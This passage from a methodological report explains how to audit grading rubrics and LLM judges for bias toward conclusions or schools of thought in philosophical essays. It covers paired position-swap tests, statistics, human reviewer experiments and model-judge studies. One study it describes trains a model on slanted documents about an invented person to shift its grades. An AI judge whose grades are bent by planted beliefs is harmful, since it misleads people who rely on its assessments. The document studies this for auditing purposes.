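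A harsh judge does little harm to a position-swap test, since taking 100 points off every essay leaves the difference between the two sides unchanged. But a change in harshness partway through can ruin the test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the average grade shifted every time, by up to 133 points. If an auditor graded all the A essays before an upgrade and all the B essays after it, that shift would look like a position gap. Auditors should therefore record the exact model version and include essays from both sides in every batch.

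### The position gap and the rubric share

With n pairs of essays, the formula for the position gap is

position gap = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

where dᵢ is the grade of essay B minus the grade of essay A in pair i. Working with differences removes variation that both essays share. Some questions are harder to write about than others, and both essays on a hard question may get low marks. If the grades on the two sides vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap compared with treating the essays as two unrelated groups.

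A position gap may come from the rubric, from unequal essays, or from a judge that favours one conclusion whatever rubric it receives. To separate the rubric's effect from the other two, the auditor has the same judge grade the same essays again with a bare prompt that tells it to grade the argument out of 24 and gives no criteria. She then subtracts the gap under the bare prompt from the gap under the rubric to estimate the rubric share, which is the part of the gap that appears only when the rubric is in the prompt.

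Suppose that essays defending the lie score 1.8 points more than their partners when the judge has the rubric, and 0.5 points more when it has only the bare prompt. The estimated rubric share is

1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 points out of 24

The 0.5 may come from the judge's preference or from slightly better essays on that side. The subtraction removes both effects, as long as they are equal under the two prompts.

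That condition can fail, because a rubric may change how much the judge's own preference affects the marks. Suppose the whole 0.5 comes from such a preference. A detailed rubric might hold the judge so closely to the listed items that its preference has no effect. The rubric would then account for all 1.8 points, and 1.3 would be too low. A loosely worded rubric might instead give the preference more room. If the judge reads "evidence" in R5 in whichever way suits the conclusion it prefers, its preference might add 1.1 points instead of 0.5. The rubric's fixed demands would then account for only 0.7 points, which is the rubric share that a judge with no preference would show. The other 0.6 points in the rubric share would come from the combination of this rubric and this judge.

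In all these cases the gap grows by 1.3 points when this judge receives this rubric, which may be all that a developer with one judge needs to know. The subtraction is only an estimate of the rubric's own contribution. Reber and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the side effects of rewriting as a separate amount added to the score.

Some evidence suggests that rubrics and judges interact in general essay grading. Sunkavalli paraphrased his rubrics and checked whether the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English. The English paraphrase must therefore have shifted some judges more than others. This result is about severity rather than preference for certain conclusions, but an auditor has no reason to assume that preferences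 are more stable. She can check by repeating the subtraction with several judges. If judges with different bare-prompt gaps produce similar rubric shares, that would suggest the rubric's contribution is roughly independent of the judge.

### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on how much the paired differences vary and on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points and she wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 point, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

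n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 3 ÷ 1)² ≈ 71 pairs

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gap she wants to detect quadruples the number, to about 283. With 30 pairs, as in the test in *MoReBench*, a study has 80% power only for gaps of at least half a standard deviation, or about 1.5 points here.

The rubric share often needs more pairs, because it is the difference between two gaps and contains the noise of both. If the differences under each prompt have a standard deviation of 3 and the correlation between the two prompts is 0.5, the rubric share for each pair also has a standard deviation of 3, and 71 pairs are still enough. If the differences are uncorrelated, the auditor needs 142 pairs.

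These figures assume that every pair is independent. Several pairs on one question are not, because their authors draw on the same arguments and the rubric is likely to affect them in similar ways. If R2 costs one defender of medical honesty two marks, it will probably cost the next one something too. With m pairs on each question and a correlation of r between the differences on the same question, the number of independent pairs that n pairs are worth is

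n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the auditor has five pairs on each of 15 questions, and r is 0.5. Her 75 pairs give only as much information as 25 independent ones. To match 71 independent pairs, she would need about 213 pairs on 43 questions. If r were 1, each question would count as a single pair, however many essays she commissioned.

Miller found a large effect of this kind in a reading test that asked several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, about three times as large. An auditor can use his formula for clustered standard errors or resample whole questions. To resample, she repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from her own, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap each time, keeping all the pairs on each question together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain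 the gap is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

The same study includes two further checks that suit a position-swap test. One is a null test, a comparison with no true difference to find. An auditor could run one on pairs of essays that defend the same conclusion, produced in the usual way and labelled A and B at random. If there is a clear gap between A and B, something is wrong with her procedure.

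The other check is to decide in advance which gaps are small enough to ignore. Otherwise, a small study can appear to show that a rubric is neutral because it failed to detect a bias. With 71 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 3, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the measured gap. If the auditor has decided to ignore gaps of less than 1 point and measures a gap of 0.2, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, which supports a claim of rough neutrality. If she measures 0.5, the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2, and the result is inconclusive because that range includes both zero and gaps too large to ignore.

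### Gaps on single items

Two biased items can cancel out and produce a position gap of zero. The averages below are from an invented example in which a judge graded many pairs of essays on whether a doctor may lie.

| Item | Essays against lying | Essays for lying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Clear thesis | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| R2 Weighs harms and benefits | 2.2 | 3.1 | +0.9 |
| R3 Strongest objection | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
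| R4 Balanced conclusion | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| R5 Evidence | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| R6 Intuitions about cases | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| Total | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0 |

Changing the weights would upset this balance, as in the earlier example. Even with the original weights, a model trained on these scores would get more reward by weighing harms and appealing to intuitions, whichever conclusion it defended. Training would therefore teach the model two disputed views about method, even though the rubric appears neutral between conclusions.

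Test theorists call this kind of gap differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as occurring when examinees of equal ability from different groups have systematically different chances of answering an item correctly. In a position-swap test, the groups are the two sides of the question, and essay quality takes the place of ability.

The evidence that two essays are equally good has to come from outside the rubric. Exam designers often use the total score as their measure of ability, but matching essays on total score would hide a bias that affected the whole rubric. If every item took half a mark from essays that argue against lying, pairing essays with equal totals would match good essays on that side with weaker ones on the other, and the score differences on each item would shrink towards zero.

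Testing many items also produces false alarms. With six independent items and a 5% level for each, the chance that at least one shows a significant gap by luck is about 26%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, can correct for this with Holm's method. For six items, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 6, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on, until one fails; that item and all those after it count as non-significant. The correction has to cover all the items, including those the auditor finds uninteresting.

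A gap on one item can also affect the gaps on others. When a judge marks every item in one response, its overall impression of the essay may affect all the marks, which is known as the halo effect. For example, a judge that marks essay A down on R2 might also give it a lower mark for the clarity of its thesis. When Sunkavalli tested six of the cheaper judges with a separate call for each criterion, the correlation he attributes to halo fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, though this was an exploratory result on school essays. If the rubric is normally applied in one call for all items, the auditor should measure the position gap that way and use separate calls only to find the items responsible.

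*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) breaks down real grades for Korean school essays by item. Three university students of Korean scored 6 essays by school pupils and 24 by language models on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the pupils' 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points.

| Criteria | Points available | Contribution to the models' lead |
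|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | +3.47 |
| Ten others on which the models led | 55 | +15.20 |
| Creative content | 10 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | 10 | −0.75 |
| Avoiding repeated words | 5 | −0.06 |
| Total | 100 | +18.35 |

Spelling and register are worth only 15 of the 100 points but account for 8.19 points of the gap, or 44.7%. That percentage can mislead because gaps in the opposite direction on other items reduce the total. By the same measure, the 12 criteria on which the models led account for 127% of the gap. In the doctor example, where the total gap is zero, percentages would be meaningless. It is therefore best to report item gaps in points.

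The breakdown shows where the models' lead came from but not whether they deserved it. Pupils may really make more spelling mistakes, and Park and Han did not match the essays for quality, whereas a position-swap test would. But how much such mistakes count was a choice made in designing the rubric. It gives half of all the points to expression, while the official Korean framework it was adapted from gives expression 10 points out of 45.

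The readers were also only partly blind. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and while scoring they recorded a guess about who wrote each essay. They also disagreed about some of the criteria on which the pupils outscored the models. For natural phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the pupils, while another gave every model a lower one. The average gap of 1.18 points on that item reflects neither reader's scores, so an auditor who uses several judges should report each judge's item gaps separately.

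## What experiments with opposed arguments have found

In several experiments, graders gave different marks to matched pieces of work that reached opposite conclusions. These results show how far a judge's own views can move a grade. They provide little evidence of how much of the gap between positions comes from the rubric, because the material was mostly research papers, false claims or political topics, and no experiment measured the gap both with and without a rubric.

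### Human referees

The classic experiment on human graders is Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977). Mahoney wrote up an invented psychology study and sent it to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for good work. Critics argued that children lose interest in an activity once the rewards stop, which behaviourists denied. In the invented study, preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and the results showed whether they kept solving puzzles after the toys stopped.

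Every copy had the same introduction and methods. One group of reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourists. For another group, Mahoney swapped the rewarded children's data with a comparison group's, so the same numbers counted against the behaviourists. He asked all the reviewers to apply the journal's criteria, and 67 of the 75 returned a review.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results for behaviourism | Results against |
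|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Both groups thought the topic was relevant, but reviewers who saw unwelcome results rated the same methods 1.8 points lower. Mahoney could also compare how often reviewers caught a misprint in the methods section, which divided eight children into three equal groups, an impossibility. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw welcome results pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome ones. Those ten reviewers were right, so an auditor who only checked whether each criticism was accurate would have missed the bias, which was in how hard each group looked for faults.

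The study has weaknesses besides its size. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. The confidence intervals in his results are centred on the test statistics, not the differences between groups, so they can't be used to judge the size of the effect. Reviewers also disagreed widely with one another. They expected agreement of about 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it ranged from −0.07 to 0.30.

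Two other groups of reviewers received material closer to philosophical essays, which consist of arguments and usually have no data of their own. They read ambiguous results with a discussion either for or against behaviourism. The average recommendation was 0.5 out of 6 with the discussion for behaviourism and 1.4 with the one against it, which was not a significant difference. This comparison shows no preference for the conclusion the reviewers agreed with, but both averages were so low that there was little room for a gap to appear.

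Later experiments on peer review mostly test whether reviewers prefer papers that report an effect to papers that find none. In the closest one, described in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two medical journals one of two versions of an invented trial. At one journal, 98% recommended publishing the version in which one antibiotic treatment worked better than the other, but only 71% recommended the version with no difference. Science News' *Reviewers prefer positive findings* reports these percentages and a similar but not significant trend at the second journal. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They also rated the identical methods section 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of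 journal submissions*.

These results resemble Mahoney's but are not a replication, because nothing suggests that the reviewers had a prior commitment to either answer about the antibiotics. The effect may also be smaller than the early studies suggest. *Metascience on Peer Review*, a field experiment in psychology, also varied whether the main result was statistically significant, and Discover notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023) used records of real submissions and found that reviewers favoured significant results, but that peer review as a whole had little effect on the distribution of results.

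In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied how people respond to arguments in online debates, rather than to research results. They found that readers' prior beliefs mattered more to persuasion than the debaters' language did.

### Model judges and the claims they believe

Zahraei and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on model judges. They assembled 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, of which they classed 442 as misinformation, 348 as harmful and 473 as subjective.

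In the simplest test, models rated the persuasiveness of bare claims on a scale from 1 to 7. One model gave a 1 to the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and a 6 to the same sentence with "cannot" instead of "can". Human raters gave both sentences a 1, because neither contains an argument. Zahraei and colleagues tested 15 models and reported results on harmful claims for 12 of them. On average, the negated claims scored 0.78 to 2.56 points higher than the originals, depending on the model.

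Zahraei and colleagues examined the judges' explanations for bare claims that had scored at least 5. In 88% of them, the judge described the claim as unsupported but still rated it highly, typically because it was generally accepted as true. In another 11%, the judge appealed vaguely to scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited specific sources that the claim did not mention. An auditor could catch most of these cases by comparing the explanation with the score.

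Bare claims differ greatly from essays, so Zahraei and colleagues ran two further tests on 100 pieces of misinformation and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the essay test, seven models gave 16,800 quality ratings to essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In the debate test, seven models gave 8,400 ratings to pairs of speeches that also shared a structure and were presented in both orders. The table gives the gaps for harmful claims, which were published for five of the seven models in each test.

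| Judge | Well-written essay with a harmful conclusion | Lead of the true side in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | −3.40 | +2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.76 | +2.05 |
| Tulu-3.1-8B | −1.29 | – |
| Aya-expanse-8b | – | +1.45 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.76 | +0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | +0.62 |

All the gaps are in the same direction, but the largest essay gap is 14 times the smallest. An auditor might reasonably consider the problem minor after testing only Llama-3.1-8B, but would find it severe after testing only Gemma-2-9b.

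Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts for judging persuasiveness, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the argument. None removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. For one version of the Tulu model, the gap on misinformation stayed between 2.40 and 2.44 points under all four prompts.

Zahraei and colleagues also emphasise that explicit instructions to be independent made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. They found that asking for explicit reasoning increased the gap in 40% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make the measured gap slightly larger about half the time by chance, so these rates are less alarming than they sound. But some increases were too large to dismiss this way. When OLMo-3-7B had to reason before judging debates about harmful claims, its gap rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

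### Belief without a fact to track

These judges may have given some claims higher marks because the claims were true. That could be a sensible shortcut, since true claims usually have better support than false ones. To test this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts to get right. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him.

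In the most striking examples, the rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6 after the favourable training, and the rating for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. The unfavourable training had the opposite effect. On average, the favourable training raised the ratings of bare praise by about 1.2 points and lowered those of strong criticism by just over 1 point. The unfavourable training raised the ratings of bare criticism by 1.3 points and lowered those of bare praise by 1.7.

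Accuracy can't explain these changes, so the experiment shows that training a model to believe something is enough to change how it grades arguments on that subject. It doesn't show how much of the gap in the other tests came from belief, and the training was much more concentrated than anything a model would normally receive about one person. Still, it may be the most relevant result for philosophy, where judges also have no agreed answer to grade against. If most of what a model read about lying to patients favoured one side, its grades could shift in the same way even if no one had trained it as a judge.

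Ordinary training may strengthen such preferences. Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3 8B from successive training stages. The gap on misinformation grew from 2.44 to 3.29 points after the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and later reinforcement learning barely changed it. The researchers attribute the increase more to the training data than to the training method, but both changed between the first two stages, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

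Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support from factual question answering in *Judging Against the Reference*. They found that a judge's scores became unreliable when the reference answer in its prompt conflicted with what the model had learned in training. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a judge will follow a standard just because it is in the prompt. A rubric written to be neutral may do little to restrain a judge that strongly favours one side.

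The 473 subjective claims come closest to philosophy, but the study documents them least well. Zahraei and colleagues list gaps by model only for harmful claims and misinformation, and the essay and debate tests used no subjective claims. The loss of 3.40 points for an essay that defends a harmful stereotype is therefore a poor guide to how many points essay A or essay B would lose. Some readers would also say that the stereotype essay deserved a lower grade, which is much harder to say of either essay about the doctor.

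Most of the models are also small or old by 2026 standards. The 12 listed for the bare-claims test have between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), except for DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. Size alone does not seem to eliminate the gap, because DeepSeek v3.2 is far larger than the others and had the second-largest gap, at 2.51 points.

### Questions on which people disagree

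Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, avoided the problem of false claims by choosing questions with two defensible answers. Their No-Consensus Benchmark contains about 900 questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste. Where they had data on human answers, they generally kept only questions on which neither answer had more than 70% support.

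Radharapu and colleagues tested five models in three roles. As an answerer, a model could choose a side or call the question debatable. As a judge, it graded short answers for both sides, written by another copy of the same model. It either compared the two directly, with a tie allowed, or scored each alone out of 10. In the debate role, two copies argued opposite sides over three rounds, and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted "debatable", ties and equal scores as neutral.

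The table shows the results for 43 moral dilemmas. In one, doctors can save four patients from paralysis only with a procedure that would paralyse a fifth patient.

| Neutral responses | Answering | Comparing two answers | Scoring each alone | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 29% | 5% |
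| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 32% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 21% | 19% |

All five models were much less neutral when they compared two answers than when they answered the question themselves. Llama 3.1 8B called about three-quarters of the dilemmas debatable, but almost always preferred one answer when comparing two. An auditor therefore can't establish that a judge is neutral by asking for its opinion on a dilemma.

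But a judge can pick a winner without being biased, because one answer may be better argued. The measures of neutrality are also not equivalent, since two answers can easily differ by a point out of 10 even if the judge has no view on the question.

When the judges scored each answer on its own, the higher-scoring side led by 1.13 points on average. This figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which side was ahead. If a judge had no preference but its scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher of two scores would also lead by 1.13 points on average. To calculate a position gap, an auditor would need to know which side scored higher each time.

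Other results give better reason to suspect the judge's own views. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model argued, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. This fits the AI debate study by Carro and colleagues, in which the judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever argued it.

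Radharapu and colleagues also observe that judges often reasoned about moral dilemmas in utilitarian terms, for example by prioritizing saving more lives. If that is typical, essay B would have an advantage even without a rubric in the prompt. However, they base this observation on examples of the judges' reasoning and do not report how often it happened.

One of their side experiments suggests that gaps may be smaller on disputed questions than on misinformation. GPT-4o graded one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", instead of developed ones. On the moral dilemmas, it gave every answer a 1 or a 2, and the two sides tied 78% of the time. By contrast, judges in the study by Zahraei and colleagues often gave high marks to bare claims they agreed with. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because GPT-4o was grading qualities such as helpfulness and depth, which one word can hardly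 have. But a judge may also reward bare agreement less when the question is open.

### A deployed test of political even-handedness

The best-known relative of the position-swap test in regular use comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a set of 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 political topics and nine types of task. Each pair makes opposing requests on one topic, such as a persuasive essay for the Democratic policy on healthcare and another for the Republican policy. The model under test answers both, and a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assesses the answers on three criteria:

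- Even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty.
- Refusals: whether the model declines either request.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher, at 97% and 96%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

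Unlike a position-swap test, this method relies on the grader to decide whether two answers are equally good, and a grader that leans towards one party can get that wrong. Suppose a model writes an essay worth 8 out of 10 for one party and an essay worth 6 for the other. If the grader overrates the second party's arguments by 2 points, both essays would score 8 and appear equally good.

The grader therefore needs its own audit. Anthropic did part of this by repeating some of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Graders agree more often by chance when most pairs get the same verdict. If two graders each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree about 82% of the time.

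In an appendix, Anthropic compares the graders on a sample of 250 prompts and reports that their even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Anthropic's staff read cases where the graders disagreed and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, as well as some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

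Both graders had the same instructions, so they seem to have applied different standards of even-handedness. Part of the difference may be technical, because Anthropic calculated Claude's grades from the model's output probabilities and could not do the same for GPT-5. But it also looks like the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Another of their examples is OpenAI's framework for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, in which a judge model looks for faults such as "asymmetric coverage", which could mean unequal length or unequal strength of argument.

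A more direct check would be to run a position-swap test on the grader itself, using answers that supporters of each party wrote and vetted. Anthropic's comparison of graders does not include such a test.

### Stronger judges and philosophical essays

No one appears to have published a replication of the essay test by Zahraei and colleagues with the strongest current models as judges, or a large position-swap test of philosophical essays with any judge. The closest result in ethics is the small position-swap test in *MoReBench*.

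The closest recent study of frontier models, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026), had 20 models play jurors with assigned ideologies and collected 432,000 decisions on controversial criminal cases. A juror's ideology strongly affected how severe its verdict was, so strong models can reach different verdicts on the same case when given an outlook. Because the ideologies were assigned, the study does not show what outlook a model brings to judging an essay by default.

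Recent work on essay grading mostly uses smaller models and varies features of the essay other than its conclusion. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models gave essays lower marks for informal language and non-native phrasing, but similar changes hardly affected their grades for mathematics, where the answer is easy to check. Philosophical essays have no easily checked answer, so features unrelated to the argument may also affect their grades.

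*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), which deliberately left out GPT-5 and Claude, proposes correcting model judges that are too strict or too lenient by comparing their scores with human grades on a small set of essays and subtracting the average error. In principle, the same method could correct a position gap, with a separate correction for each side. But the human grades would have to be free of the same bias, and Mahoney's findings about reviewers are a reason to check that first.

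## Checking one rubric against several schools of thought

A position-swap test can miss a rubric's philosophical commitment when both essays share it. One utilitarian might argue that a doctor may lie because the lie spares the patient distress, and another that he may not because such lies destroy patients' trust. They reach opposite conclusions, but both weigh harms and benefits, so both can earn full marks on R2. The gap on that item will then be about zero. The test won't show that an absolutist about honesty would lose marks on R2, because neither essay argues from that view.

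Many disputes have more than two sides. A Kantian and a virtue ethicist might both forbid a doctor's lie, the first because it violates a duty and the second because an honest doctor would not tell it. A rubric can favor one argument over the other, and averaging the scores of all the essays against lying would hide the difference.

The small position-swap test in *MoReBench* has the first weakness. Its instructions told the experts to weigh competing values, show humility about difficult trade-offs and not subscribe to any particular moral theory, so the essays for opposite conclusions used much the same method. Random assignment is a more serious problem than the test's small size. In each of the 30 cases, one group of experts argued for a randomly assigned conclusion and a second group argued for the alternative. The test then compared the two groups' average scores, which were 0.53 and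 0.55. If the rubrics favoured the utilitarian conclusion every time, each group would get that advantage in about half the cases, and most of it would cancel out. The similar averages suggest that the two groups wrote equally well, but they are weak evidence that the rubrics favour no school.

### Building a school matrix

A school matrix is a table that records whether the best essay from each school of thought can earn the marks for each rubric item. The auditor begins by choosing schools whose members are likely to write on the question. At least two of the schools should reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so she can tell a bias against a conclusion from a bias against a theory.

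The auditor then needs the best possible essay from each school. A published defence by an adherent is a good source if she can cut it to the required length without weakening it. Otherwise she can commission one. The writer shouldn't see the rubric first, because they might tailor the essay to it.

The judge grades every essay on every item. An essay can lose a mark because it is weak or because the item excludes its author's view. To tell which, the auditor asks of each lost mark whether the author could earn it through a revision she would still endorse. If so, the author revises the essay and the judge grades it again. If the author could earn the mark only by asserting something she denies, or by arguing at length for something she considers irrelevant, the auditor flags that item for that essay.

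Each cell needs only one of three entries. "Yes" means the school's best essay can earn full marks. "No" means it can't without abandoning the school's view. "Depends" means it can on one reasonable reading of the item but not on another. The auditor flags "Depends" cells too, because the rubric's author has left the judge to decide whether the school can do well.

### The matrix for the lying doctor

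The matrix below covers the six-item rubric and five schools, three of which are new here. Virtue ethicists judge an act by what a person of good character would do. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Particularists deny that morality rests on general principles, because a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for nothing in another. The entries come from an analysis of the rubric's wording, not from a judge's grades.

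| Item | Act utilitarian | Kantian | Virtue ethicist | Contractualist | Particularist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Clear thesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| R2 Weighs harms and benefits | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| R3 Strongest objection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R4 Balanced conclusion | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| R5 Evidence | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
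| R6 Intuitions about cases | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | No |
| Highest total, generous readings | 24 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Highest total, strict readings | 16 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 12 |

On R1, the particularist claims that the general question has no general answer. This claim is clear, but a judge who expects a yes or no may treat it as an evasion.

The Kantian in essay A cannot satisfy R2, being an absolutist who considers the weighing irrelevant. (*MoReBench* defines Kantian deontology more broadly, to include a duty to promote other people's happiness.) The contractualist compares the strongest complaint any one person could make against a rule and refuses to add up small benefits across many people, so she loses marks if "weighs" means finding a total. The virtue ethicist can describe whom a kind doctor would notice and worry about, but a judge may want an explicit balance of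 harms and benefits.

R4 is a problem only if it requires the conclusion itself to give weight to both sides. That reading excludes the strict utilitarian and the absolutist. It also excludes the particularist, who can't promise in advance that both considerations count in the case at hand.

Only the Kantian is at risk on R5, and only if "evidence" means data. The other four can make some use of facts about how patients react, even if they disagree about what those facts show.

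R6 produces the most flags. A utilitarian can discuss a case where her principle seems repugnant and argue that the intuition is mistaken. This earns marks if "tests" permits that result and loses them if the principle has to fit the intuition. A strict Kantian faces the same problem because she holds that it is wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and most people think it is right. A virtue ethicist may have nothing the judge recognises as a principle, and a particularist has no principle to test.

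The last two rows give the highest total out of 24 that each school could reach if its essays lost all four marks on every closed item. Under generous readings, which count "Depends" as open, the schools are at most 4 points apart. Under strict readings, they range from 8 to 20. These totals are ceilings, not predicted grades, and a real judge would give partial credit. But a test that used only utilitarian and Kantian essays could not show that contractualists can score highest under strict readings, or that particularists have a problem with R6 under any reading.

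Neither a flag nor a single dissenting school is by itself a reason to change the item. The matrix gives each school one view, but Kantians disagree among themselves about lying, and utilitarians about intuitions. If members of a school would fill in a cell differently, the auditor can split that school's column.

### A rubric for Newcomb's problem

The same method works outside ethics. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

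Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that she performs it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected amounts are

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so they recommend taking one box. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it brings about. The money is already in place, so they assign the same probability, q, to the million being there whichever act she chooses:

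closed box only: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

Suppose a rubric gives four marks to an essay that "notes that the choice cannot change what is in the boxes". This item looks safer than anything in the doctor rubric because both sides accept the fact it requires. An auditor who checked only whether anyone denies that fact would approve the item.

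The two schools disagree about whether the fact matters. It is the main premise of the causal theorist's argument, so her essay earns the marks automatically. The evidential theorist thinks the fact is true but irrelevant, because the choice is still excellent evidence about what the box contains. Her cell should be "Depends", because her marks depend on what the judge requires. If a mention is enough, she can earn the marks in one sentence when she describes her opponent's argument. If the essay must use the fact as a reason, she can't earn full marks without changing sides.

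The rubric's omissions add to the advantage. Both schools also accept that the choice is strong evidence of what the predictor did. This is the evidential theorist's central premise, but the rubric gives no marks for stating it, while it gives four for her opponent's.

Adding a third column, for functional decision theory, makes the item look worse. Functional decision theorists also take one box, but because they think the agent should choose as if she were settling the output of the reasoning that the predictor modelled. They agree that her choice has no causal effect on the box, but they think the prediction depends on it in another sense, so they would find "cannot change" misleading. A position-swap test that sorted essays by conclusion would group theirs with the evidential theorist's, although the two schools object to the item for different reasons.

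### How *MoReBench* tried to stay neutral

*MoReBench*, published in October 2025, is the largest attempt to write ethics rubrics that don't favor any school of thought. In 58.6% of its 1,000 cases, a model has to advise a person, and in the other 41.4% it has to decide for itself as an AI agent. Some cases come from earlier collections of everyday and AI-safety dilemmas, and others from case studies, the ethics literature and student ethics debates. Each case has its own rubric of 20 to 49 items.

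The experts assigned every item to one of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What its items reward | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | Explaining how the considerations combine | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifying the available actions and their implications | 16.1% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% |
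| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

Nearly 79% of the items have a weight of +2 or +3, and fewer than one in ten have a negative weight.

Under the instructions, rubrics had to be "as theory-neutral as possible", which meant covering every morally relevant consideration without naming or relying on an explicit theory. Items also had to be general enough to appear in most good answers, not just in one line of argument, though Zhu and Lazar later judged that many were not. A second expert then reviewed each rubric and could add, reword, reweight or remove items. This expert was instructed to remove items that assumed claims a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject, which is close to a ban on philosophical commitments. The research team checked the result.

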